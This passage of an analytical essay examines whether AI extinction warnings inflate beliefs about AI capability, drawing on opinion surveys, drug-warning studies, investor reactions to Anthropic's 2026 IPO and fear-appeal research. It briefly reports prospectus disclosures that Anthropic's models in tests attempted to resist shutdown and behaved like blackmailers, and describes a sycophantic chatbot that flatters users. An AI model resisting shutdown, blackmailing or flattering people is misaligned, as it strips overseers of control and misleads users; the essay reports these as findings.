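The estimates don't show whether the audience came to think AI more capable or only more dangerous, because each is the product of two chances: that a capable enough system will arrive, and that it will cause disaster if it does. Suppose one listener began with a 55 percent chance of arrival and a 90 percent chance of disaster, or about 50 percent overall. She could reach 70 percent by raising only the chance of arrival, to 78 percent. Another began at 80 percent for arrival and 60 percent for disaster, or 48 percent overall. To reach 70 percent,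 he must have come to see the system as more dangerous, because even certainty that it would arrive would bring him only to 60. Kestin and Soares's survey would record almost the same change for both. Soares's argument is mostly about the chance of disaster if the system arrives, so that chance probably moved more, but respondents weren't asked about the two separately. The estimates in Georgiadis's surveys have the same ambiguity.

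### People who reject the warning

A warning can raise capability beliefs only in people who accept at least part of it. In 2023, pollsters asked Americans whether they agreed with the extinction statement, and asked the roughly 31 percent who did not to explain why. The most common reason, which 36 percent of them gave, was that other problems matter more. Nearly 22 percent said AI was not a threat yet, 9 percent thought people would always control it, and 5 percent said it was not capable of such harm, often because it has no feelings or will of its own.

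These objectors took the warning to imply that AI is powerful, found that unbelievable, and rejected the warning, which is the opposite of the reasoning the critics fear. People don't always know why they disagree, so the percentages are only a rough guide to their reasons. But these doubters would have to be convinced that AI is capable before they accepted the warning, so honest speakers as well as salesmen have a reason to talk about what AI can do. What AI has done since 2023 is much better evidence against "not yet" and "not capable" than any statement could be.

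Warnings seem to change AI experts' views less than the public's. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 experts, two-thirds of them academics. Each read one of four passages, chosen at random: a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid forecast *Situational Awareness*, or a Wired article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. They rated nine statements before and after reading. Some were about capability, such as that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and others were about danger, such as that catastrophic risks are overstated.

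Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance, and the vivid forecast had about the same effect as the Wired article. With fewer than 30 people per passage, only a large effect would have been detectable. Still, this is one of the few surveys to ask about capability and danger separately, and the answers went together. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 3.57 for the claim that existing methods can produce AGI, against 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry, though the sample included only about ten safety researchers. It is unclear which belief comes first. Someone may worry about AI because they expect it to become powerful, or they may have come to expect this after entering a field whose members often talk about powerful AI.

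### Support and trust are different from capability

Several experiments that look relevant measured support for AI, not beliefs about what it can do. One is *Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), which Hou and colleagues cite as evidence that talk of risk can shape opinion. Another is *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier experiment in a nationally representative American survey. People who read about AI as a source of social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference to support.

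Lower support for a technology doesn't show how capable people think it is. Someone who turns against nuclear power after reading about Chernobyl has not concluded that reactors produce little electricity. So the critics could accept both of these results and still be right that warnings make AI look powerful. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* reports two German experiments that varied whether the message stressed risk or progress. People read a news-style article in one and used a chatbot in the other, but both experiments studied how people judge AI as a source of scientific information.

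Warnings about a defect seem to make AI look worse. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters its users and agrees with them. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no measurable effect. A label that disclosed the sycophancy lowered people's trust in how well the chatbot performs, and one that also described the effects on users lowered their rating of the quality of its answers by 0.14 standard deviations. These changes were small, and people remained about as susceptible to the chatbot's advice.

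So a warning doesn't necessarily make people think AI is more capable. But flattery is a defect, like the fire risk in Newport's imaginary Ford trucks, whereas the danger in an extinction warning comes from AI's abilities. No study seems to have compared the two kinds of warning directly.

### What drug warnings do

Researchers have studied a similar question in medicine for longer. A patient who reads that a pill has serious side effects might decide that it must be strong. People tend to cite Steinhart, Carmon and Trope's *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (2013) as evidence that warnings can increase sales. In one experiment, smokers saw an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes, with or without a health warning. When the smokers expected the cigarettes soon, those who had seen the warning bought fewer. When they expected to wait three months, those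 who had seen it bought more. Advertisements for an artificial sweetener and for treatments for hair loss and erectile dysfunction produced a similar pattern.

This supports the critics less than it appears to. Steinhart and colleagues attribute the result to trust. People think more abstractly about distant things, so they see a warning about a distant product as a sign that the seller is honest. They could respond this way without concluding that the cigarettes were stronger. Applied to AI, the result would suggest that a company can gain customers by warning about products that are still some way off. That is a version of the sales-pitch view, but it doesn't require the public to change its beliefs about what AI can do.

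*How Side Effects Can Improve Treatment Efficacy* (Schenk, Fadai and Büchel, 2024) comes closer to testing whether people infer power from danger. The researchers told 77 healthy volunteers that a nasal spray might contain fentanyl, a powerful painkiller. It never did, but some sprays contained capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, which caused a mild burning feeling. When the researchers then applied painful heat, volunteers reported less pain after the spray that burned. The reduction was larger among people who generally see side effects as evidence that a drug is working.

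If people who hear AI warnings respond like the volunteers, the same warning would raise capability beliefs only in some of them, depending on whether they already assume that dangerous things are powerful. An average over everyone might then hide the effect. But the volunteers felt their noses burn, which is much stronger evidence than being told about a danger.

Warnings can also make a risk seem smaller. In experiments published in 2017, Sivanathan and Kakkar found that people judged a drug less risky when its advertisement listed minor side effects along with serious ones than when it listed only the serious ones. People seem to average the risks in a list instead of adding them up. A warning that lists human extinction alongside homework cheating might make AI seem less dangerous for the same reason.

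### The missing experiment

To settle the matter, an experiment would have to vary claims about danger and capability separately. A warning of extinction implies that AI will eventually be very capable, so the experiment should vary what the text says about AI now. A text can consistently say that AI may one day kill everyone and that today's models are nowhere near able to.

One could randomly assign people to six groups. The first would read a short extinction warning, like the 2023 statement, that doesn't describe what AI can do. The second would read the same warning with a paragraph on the limits of current models, and the third would read it with a paragraph on recent feats, such as the July break-ins. The fourth and fifth groups would read those two paragraphs without the warning, and the sixth would read something unrelated. Comparing the first group with the sixth would show whether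 a warning by itself makes people think AI is more capable. Comparing the second with the fourth would show whether it still does so when paired with the paragraph on limits.

Some survey questions should have answers that researchers can check, so that they can tell whether a warning made beliefs more accurate or inflated them. Participants might judge whether any AI model has completed a simulated attack on an undefended company network without help (true) and whether any could take over every computer in the world today (false). They should then give separate probabilities that a system able to kill everyone will exist by some date and that it would do so if it existed. Many people find conditional questions like the second one confusing, so the researchers would need to test the wording on a small group first.

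Everyone should answer the questions about AI only after reading, so that the researchers don't need new questions for a second round, as Hou and colleagues did. The researchers should ask again some weeks later, because the effect of Steinhart and colleagues' warnings changed over time. The nasal spray trial suggests that people tend to think of dangerous things as powerful, so the researchers should also ask about this tendency before the reading.

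A study needs about 400 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups. With six groups, that makes 2,400 people, three times as many as Hou and colleagues had. Paying each participant $16.50, as they did, would cost about $40,000, though shorter texts would cost less.

If the bare warning led people to believe the false statement about today's models, the critics would be right that it creates hype. If it raised only people's estimate of the chance that a dangerous system will exist one day, they would have drawn the inference that the warning logically requires, and whether that counted as hype would depend on how likely such a system really is. If it raised only their estimate of the chance of disaster given such a system, it would have informed them about the danger without making the industry seem more powerful.

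## Whether investors treat danger as a reason to buy

Share prices may be a better guide than surveys to what people conclude from a warning, because investors, unlike survey participants, lose money if they are wrong about AI. Critics who call extinction warnings a sales pitch expect the warnings to make AI companies more valuable. They reason that a technology that could kill everyone must be powerful, and that frightened companies and governments may have to buy AI to defend themselves against it.

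The opposite prediction is that warnings bring regulation, lawsuits and delay. Anthropic experienced this in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare. The White House had worried that people could get around the guardrails on one of them, Fable 5. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. Semafor reported that a group of AI experts defended Anthropic by arguing that Fable was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting security holes. That argument might reassure officials, but investors don't want to hear it about a company's best product.

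Lawyers can also use a warning against the company that issued it. On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued Anthropic and four other developers to block further work on the most advanced models. They cited company leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

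### What danger does to the value of a share

The two chances behind a headline percentage affect the value of a share differently. In the earlier example, Ann and Ben gave different odds that a capable enough system would exist by 2040. Suppose the disaster they fear is extinction. A share in an AI company will be worth $300 if the system arrives safely, $50 if it never arrives, and nothing if everyone dies. A share in a brewery will be worth $100 unless everyone dies. The average worth of each share is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its chance. The numbers are invented, so only the direction of the changes matters.

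| Investor | System arrives | Disaster if it does | AI share | Brewery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 20% | $145 | $90 |
| Ann, after a warning that changes only the danger | 50% | 30% | $130 | $85 |
| Ann, after a warning that changes only the chance of arrival | 60% | 20% | $164 | $88 |
| Ben | 90% | 11% | $245 | $90 |

Greater danger makes both shares worth less. The AI share loses more, because extinction happens only if someone builds the powerful system the company hopes to sell. A greater chance that someone builds that system makes the AI share worth more, even though it also raises the chance of extinction from 10 to 12 percent. Ann and Ben both put the chance of extinction at about 10 percent, but Ben would pay $100 more for the AI share.

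So in this example, danger alone is never a reason to buy. An investor who buys after hearing a warning must have concluded something else from it, most likely that AI will be more capable or arrive sooner than she had thought.

A smaller disaster is worse for the AI company's relative value than the end of the world. If the system killed a million people and the survivors shut the company down, the AI share would still be worth nothing, but the brewery share would keep its $100. An investor choosing between the two shares therefore has more reason to worry about an AI accident than about the end of the world. Investors told reporters something close to this in September.

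### What investors said in September

For *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked analysts and investors about the warnings two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said that investors did not care about the AI apocalypse, and that whether a company might end civilisation did not come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh, head of technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said that investors were focused on revenue because it had grown so fast.

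Singh thought the warnings might even help, because a severe enough threat would make spending on AI necessary for companies and governments, not just desirable. He said of the attention the warnings were attracting, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow." An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, and a roadshow is the series of presentations it gives beforehand to interest buyers.

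Singh's argument works much better for hacking than for extinction. A bank that fears AI-assisted hackers can pay for an AI model to find the holes in its software first, much as the members of Project Glasswing used Mythos. Buying access to a model wouldn't protect the bank from a superintelligence that kills everyone. So investors who welcome a warning of extinction for the reason Singh gives are probably thinking of a nearer and smaller danger.

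Other investors saw a threat to their money. Paul Kedrosky told Peck that investors were "all over the map", and that some feared the talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic. If the company issued new shares to the government, existing shareholders would own a smaller fraction of it. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried far more about security and operational failures than about the end of humanity. He gave the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good deal of its market value after releasing a faulty software update.

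Four people are a small sample, and what they told a reporter may differ from what they do with their clients' money. They also had reason to sound calm about companies they recommend or hold. But their answers are consistent with the table. None of them said the danger itself made the shares attractive, and those who thought the warnings would help all pointed to future sales.

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) satirised the problem by imagining the legal warnings that Anthropic's lawyers would have to write. In one, the company conceded that its products might bring about the collapse of civilisation, "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission. Also, China." A week later, AFP's headline, *AI doomsday warnings unlikely to slow IPOs but questions linger* (2026), predicted that the listings would go ahead. The prediction turned out to be right about Anthropic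 but was already doubtful about OpenAI, because Sam Altman had postponed its listing on Saturday 12 September, citing safety concerns. A company may have several reasons to postpone a listing, but if Altman's explanation is true, safety concerns delayed one of the biggest share sales ever planned.

### When the warnings turned into a call to slow down

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the same Saturday, and AI-related shares around the world fell on Monday 14 September, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026). Investors were reacting to the prospect of an industry-wide slowdown, which they worried would hurt companies across the sector and discourage customers from adopting AI. Two Anthropic employees had talked about the death of all humans earlier in the week Amodei published, and Peck had found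 most investors unconcerned.

This is weak evidence. Altman's postponement became public on the same day as Amodei's essay and may have caused part of the fall. The companies whose shares fell were also not the ones giving the warnings, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed yet. A company that sells chips to AI developers would lose business in a slowdown whether or not anyone believed AI could cause extinction.

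Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, did not think investors would necessarily mind the calls to slow down. He told CNBC that they would mind if the companies said they would not go public, use more computing power or train more models, but "that's not what they're saying." Anthropic had agreed to buy $517 billion worth of computing over the 11 months to August. On this view, investors were discounting the warnings as talk and would respond only if the companies committed to steps that would hurt their own business.

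Anthropic's legal form might have given investors some reason to take the talk of danger seriously. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said this might lead some investors to value the shares less. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised buyers to check whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models.

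### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic's public offering was the first chance to see what investors would pay for a company that warns of human extinction. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent a confidential draft registration to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). By mid-September the company was considering raising as much as $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion, though Randall reports that the talks were preliminary.

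Euronews' *Anthropic IPO filing warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity'* (2026) revealed the most quoted part of Anthropic's IPO prospectus on 29 September, about four weeks before the public filing. In about 90 pages of risk factors, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out how many conditions this statement contains. Evan Hubinger had said in September that he and his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone, but in the prospectus Anthropic says only that such concerns exist.

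Other passages in the same section were more specific about what the models already do. In tests, Anthropic's models had shown "attempts to resist shutdown" and "behavior resembling blackmail", and the most capable ones could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to build chemical or biological weapons. Buyers could learn more about present capabilities from these passages than from the sentence about humanity, but most headlines were about that sentence.

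Politicians from both parties objected to the sale. David Sacks said the IPO "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. According to DMNews, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei after the filing that someone should examine the risks more closely before the stock market was exposed to them. The day before trading began, she accused Anthropic of failing to answer for the possible threat to Americans' retirement savings and asked the SEC to protect investors.

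Index funds strengthen Warren's point about retirement savings. Many Americans save through these funds, which buy shares in every company on a list such as the S&P 500 without evaluating any of them. Once Anthropic joins such a list, savers who read its warnings and disliked them will own part of it anyway, so their purchases won't show how they reacted to the warnings.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, about the risks that Anthropic was taking. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have since signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. On the evening the statement came out, Anthropic set its price at $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78, because demand was strong, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

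Anthropic sold 980 million shares and raised $81.3 billion. That was a record for an IPO, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened on Thursday 19 November at $111.50, dropped to about $97 within half an hour, and closed at $97.17.

DMNews wrote that investors read the warning and bought $81 billion of shares "anyway". Anthropic's pitch to buyers gives little support to a critic of the industry who might say they bought because of the warning. In the roadshow video, Amodei talked of creating "an age of miracles" and also said that Anthropic must manage the technology's risks carefully. If investors saw danger as a reason to buy, one would expect the company to have put more of it in the pitch.

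Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning in public that AI able to improve itself could cause extinction while boasting to prospective investors that such AI is their "competitive advantage". If he is right, investors were buying the capability, and they heard about it directly from Anthropic rather than inferring it from a warning.

### Reading the first-day price

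The rise on the first day is easy to calculate:

97.17 / 83 − 1 = 0.17, or 17 percent

It is also close to ordinary. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida whose records of American IPOs go back to 1980, puts the average first-day rise at roughly 19 percent. That average includes many small companies, and the dot-com boom pulls it up, since new shares rose by about 65 percent on average in 1999 and 2000. But SpaceX, a giant listing in the same year as this one, also rose 19 percent on its first day, from $135 to $161, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026).

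Most IPOs rise at first because companies deliberately sell their shares somewhat cheaply. Randolph Beatty and Ritter argued in 1986 that the discount has to be larger when a company is harder to value, because buyers want compensation for the uncertainty. A dangerous company's shares might therefore rise more on the first day because investors were nervous about it. Kathleen Hanley found in 1993 that shares priced above the planned range also tend to rise more afterwards. Anthropic priced its shares above the range, so its 17 percent rise looks modest.

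If warnings affected what investors were willing to pay, most of the effect would be in the $83 share price, not in what happened next. Whether that price looks high or low depends on the comparison. Counting shares that employees and others have a right to receive, it valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, which was 55 percent more than the $965 billion of its last private funding round in May but a quarter less than the $2 trillion that people were discussing in September. A critic could cite the first comparison as proof that the autumn's warnings had raised Anthropic's value, and Sacks could cite the second as proof that they had lowered it.

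Neither would have taken revenue into account. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier, and reportedly projects about $200 billion for 2028. ION Analytics expected many investors to buy simply because they thought such growth would continue. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, they were paying about 23 times annualized revenue as of the end of July. That is a high multiple, but the sales alone could explain why they wanted the shares.

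### How an event study works

Economists try to isolate the effect of one piece of news with an event study. They compare what a share did around the time of the news with what it would probably have done without it:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

expected return = α + β × market return

The return is the percentage change in price over a day. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return on days when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from perhaps a year of trading before the event, leaving out the last few days in case the news leaked. They add up the abnormal returns over the day of the event and a day or so on either side.

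Suppose an AI share has a β of 1.5 and an α of zero. On the day after a warning, the market falls 1 percent and the share falls 4 percent. The expected return is −1.5 percent, so the abnormal return is −2.5 percent. If the share's abnormal returns usually have a standard deviation of 3 percent, an abnormal fall of 2.5 percent is not unusual, and the warning would have to move the price by about 6 percent before researchers could confidently distinguish its effect from chance.

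Many AI shares move far more than that without any warnings. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 15.5 percent on 14 October because investors feared it could not borrow cheaply enough. In November it rose 25 percent after announcing its results, then fell 7 percent the next day (Condon, 2026, *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount*).

Averaging many events would help, because random movements partly cancel out. With nine unrelated warnings, the standard deviation of the average would be a third as large, so an effect of 2 percent would stand out. But the September warnings came within a few days of each other, and AI shares tend to rise and fall together, so the price movements of nine companies on the same Monday are closer to one observation than to nine.

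Anthropic's first day of trading can look like enthusiasm or disappointment, depending on the starting price. The stock had no trading history from which to estimate β, so assume for simplicity that β is 1 and α is zero. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3 percent that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Someone who bought at the offer price therefore made an abnormal return of 17.1 + 2.3 = 19.4 percent. But most of the public could buy only once trading had begun. Someone who paid the opening price lost 13 percent by the close, or nearly 11 percent after allowing for the market.

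### What else moved the prices

An event study can remove the market's general movement, but not other news about the same companies. In the week of Anthropic's flotation, financing costs were rising and Democrats were promising to crack down on the industry. Nvidia's shares had dropped 4 percent on the Monday after the abrupt departure of Jensen Huang, who has since returned as chief executive. American indexes reached seven-month lows on Anthropic's first day of trading, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The Irish Times' *Never mind the ‘risk to humanity’, Anthropic’s IPO raises more prosaic concerns* (2026) warned of a more ordinary worry among some investors, that companies might be bringing too much stock to market at once.

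Some investors had other reasons to buy. Nvidia agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, which partly supports a customer for its chips.

American law requires companies to tell investors what could go wrong, and shareholders can sue over a serious risk that a company left out, so lawyers tend to include everything. Anthropic had little choice about mentioning the danger in its prospectus, so the mention is poor evidence of a marketing plan. Amodei's essays, which no law required, are a better place to look for one.

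Markets rose when Anthropic published the filing in late October, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears* (Lim, 2026). Besides its warnings, the filing gave investors their first full view of the company's accounts. That is a more likely reason for the rise than a sentence about extinction that Euronews had reported a month before. Share prices should respond only to information that is new to investors, and Amodei had been giving his own odds of disaster in public for more than a year.

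Analysts told Lim that the disclosures could attract regulators but also showed that Anthropic was open about its problems. This resembles the cigarette experiment, in which smokers seem to have taken a health warning as a sign of an honest seller. An investor may trust a company more for admitting that its models misbehave without thinking more highly of the models.

A cleaner test came after the flotation, when Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Luria thought investors would mind this kind of step, and their reaction could now be measured in Anthropic's own shares. If the shares fell by more than those of similar companies when the news came out, investors saw the delay as a real cost. The shares had traded for only six full or partial days before the announcement, too few to estimate β, so researchers would need to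 use an estimate from comparable companies.

### Evidence from other disclosures and from interest rates

Research on company filings suggests that investors can be slow to react to written warnings. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared American companies' annual and quarterly reports with their previous ones. Companies that changed the wording substantially went on to have lower returns, and changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Yet share prices barely moved when the reports came out. A steady share price after a filing therefore doesn't prove that investors judged the risks harmless, because they may not have read the whole report.

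Those studies mostly concern dangers to a single company, such as a lawsuit or the loss of a big customer. Extinction threatens every company, and Peck observes that it is hard to hedge, or offset with another investment. Interest rates are a better guide than share prices to whether investors expect it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, 2023) argues that people would save less if they expected AI either to kill them soon, because they would see less point in saving, or to make them rich, because they would need the money less. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. The paper concludes from the low long-term rates of the time that investors expected neither outcome soon.

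In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the idea with something close to an event study. They looked at American bond yields, the interest rates that governments and companies pay to borrow, around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth, came to see extinction and extreme abundance as less likely, or both. If each new model had convinced investors that superintelligence was near, one would expect yields to have risen.

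The events they studied were new models, not warnings, and came before the advances of 2026. Repeating the study around 8 and 12 September would show whether bond investors took the autumn's warnings more seriously, although yields respond to many other things. Borrowing costs rose that autumn, which is consistent with the argument about saving, but Condon attributes the rise partly to fears of inflation and partly to the AI sector.

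## Whether warnings lead to action or to resignation

Investors can act on a warning within minutes by selling their shares, but most other people first have to work out what they can do. A frightened person who can't think of anything may do nothing. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly with messages about smoking, tetanus and other health threats.

### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

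By about 1990, many experiments on fear appeals had found that scarier messages were more persuasive, but others had found that such messages backfired. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed an explanation, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). The model is "parallel" because people who feel threatened can try to reduce the danger or their own fear.

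People who hear a warning first judge how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is to happen to them. Anyone who finds the threat trivial or irrelevant ignores the warning. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. American officials announced in 1988 that 80 million households should test for it, and the test was cheap and simple. Hardly anyone responded, because people underestimated the danger and assumed their own homes had less radon than average.

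People who do feel threatened then judge whether an action works, which Witte calls response efficacy, and whether they can carry it out, which she calls self-efficacy. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will use it, which Witte calls danger control. Someone who thinks it is too late for sunscreen is still afraid, so he stops thinking about skin cancer, denies that he is at risk, or decides that the people warning him are manipulating him. Witte calls this fear control. In her model, the size of the threat determines how strongly people react, and efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or the fear.

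Witte thinks people weigh a threat against their ability to cope with it. If they are confident they can cope, a scarier message makes them more willing to act. If they see no remedy, they give up at once. People in between act until the threat seems too great for the remedy, a moment she calls the critical point, and then give up. By this reasoning, a speaker who goes from "AI might help someone make a pathogen" to "AI might kill everyone" could lose some of the people the smaller warning had prompted to act.

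Witte remarks that messages about risk often describe the threat without saying what to do about it, and extinction warnings often do the same. The 2023 statement asked for the risk to be a global priority but gave readers nothing to do. Witte expects fear control when people both dread a hazard and know little about it, and she gives reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology as examples. AI is probably another such hazard.

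After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European governments tried to calm people by telling them that reactors in their own countries were safe. A poll near two French nuclear power stations suggests that this did not address most people's concerns. Only 11 percent wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 percent wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. Another 43 percent asked about preventing accidents and the effects of radiation.

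Witte's model fits AI badly in one respect. Witte counts angry protest by people who live near a reactor as fear control, along with denial. But an ordinary person can't make a frontier model safe on her own, and protest is one of the few ways she has of reducing the danger. The useful responses to AI are mostly collective, such as laws, treaties and pressure on companies. Response efficacy then means believing that a law would work, and self-efficacy means believing that one can help pass it.

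People worried about AI may also be tempted to use the model to dismiss doubters. It lists feeling manipulated as one of the ways people control fear, so they could claim that anyone who calls the warnings a sales pitch is secretly frightened. But the doubters may simply find the critics' arguments convincing.

### How well fear appeals work

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people in total. On average, people who saw a frightening message ended up 0.29 standard deviations closer to what it recommended than people who saw a milder message or none. This means that a random person from the first group would be closer to the message's advice than a random person from the second about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the message had no effect.

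In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) repeated the earlier review with stricter criteria for including studies. The two reviews overlap a good deal and share an author, so neither independently confirms the other.

| Effect, in standard deviations | Tannenbaum and colleagues | Bigsby and Albarracín |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.31 |
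| With efficacy information | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Without it | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Environmental or social topics | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The row for efficacy information covers either kind of efficacy in the first review but only response efficacy in the second. In both reviews, leaving it out cut the effect roughly in half but did not reverse it. Tannenbaum and colleagues reported finding no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

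That is true of the averages, but individual experiments have gone the other way. In a 2000 experiment, a frightening message about bulimia moved people 1.4 standard deviations towards its advice when it told them that asking for help would be easy, but 0.6 standard deviations away when it told them that asking would be hard. Each half of the experiment had only 22 participants.

Critics of fear appeals think the averages overstate how well they work. Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok argued in 2013 that reviewers should count only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured what people did, which left very few. According to Bigsby and Albarracín, the overall effect on behaviour in those studies was 0.11, from eight comparisons, which could easily be due to chance. Strong fear appeals did 0.31 better when both kinds of efficacy were high than when either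 was low. In 2018 Kok and several colleagues went further and argued that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, which prompted at least seven published replies, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*.

Supporters and critics of fear appeals agree that fear works better with a remedy attached, but disagree about whether fear alone does a little good or none. For AI, the critics' doubt about whether fear changes behaviour seems more important. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved people's attitudes to vaccines and their intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies checked whether people got the vaccine, and in that study the frightening message made no difference.

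Tannenbaum and colleagues found a similar gap. Messages that stressed only how bad the outcome would be changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour, whereas messages that also stressed the reader's own risk changed all three. In the 21 comparisons of the two, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. Extinction is already about as bad as an outcome can be, so a speaker probably gains little by making it sound worse. Explaining why the danger could arrive within the listener's lifetime may do more.

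In the second review, telling people that the recommended action works made a fear appeal more effective, but telling them that they could do it did not. This is encouraging for people who warn about AI, because it is much easier to argue that a treaty would reduce the danger than that one person's letter to a senator would. But almost no experiments have varied the two kinds of information separately, and 80 percent of the messages were about health, where people usually carry out the remedy themselves.

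Frightening messages about environmental and social problems had an effect of only 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer. Of these topics, environmental and social problems are the most like AI risk, because nobody can solve them alone. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 for a similar group of studies, so the true figure is uncertain.

### A gloomy message in 63 countries

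*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Some read a passage of literature, and the rest did one of eleven exercises that behavioural scientists had proposed for making people care more about the climate. One exercise was reading a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, and another was writing a letter for a child to read in the future.

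Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as higher carbon taxes. They also said whether they would share a fact on social media about food and carbon emissions. Finally, they could do a tedious task, searching up to eight pages of numbers for particular combinations. The researchers paid to have a real tree planted for each page a participant finished.

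The gloomy message raised people's willingness to share the fact by 12.1 percent, the biggest gain in the study. But no exercise raised belief in climate change by more than 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the most effective one tried to make climate change feel closer in time and place. People who saw the gloomy message also planted fewer trees than people who read the passage of literature. The message reduced support for climate policy among those who began with low or moderate belief in climate change.

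Vlasceanu and colleagues offer several explanations for why some exercises reduced tree planting. Those exercises also took the longest, so people may have run out of patience. But some still reduced planting after the researchers adjusted for the time they took. Another explanation is that vivid descriptions of the consequences may have made planting a few trees seem futile. If so, the message lowered response efficacy, but apparently only for this small remedy, since average support for climate policy did not fall.

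Someone frightened by an extinction warning could similarly think signing a petition is pointless and still want a law. The sharing result is also a reason not to expect much action from the people who spread Jacob Coxon's resignation post, since the message people most wanted to share made them less willing to do something laborious.

Belief in climate change varied little between countries, averaging 86 out of 100, but willingness to share the fact ranged from 18 percent in Latvia to 93 percent in Kenya. People with similar beliefs can evidently behave very differently, perhaps because of what their friends and neighbours think is normal. Reminding people of their own part in the problem doesn't seem to help. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later comparison of many strategies, found that telling people the size of their carbon footprint did not change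 their behaviour.

### Fear and hope about AI

A master's student at the University of Oxford ran a similar experiment on AI with 1,200 Americans. A control group read no article about AI, and three other groups each read a different one. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. The first article stopped there. The second took a hopeful view and described promising efforts to reduce the risk. The third moved from fear to hope.

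The frightening article raised people's estimate of the risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Readers of the frightening article were a third as likely as the control group to call the risk extremely low, and 9 percent of them called it extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. They also found it less credible than readers found the other articles, which reduced its effect.

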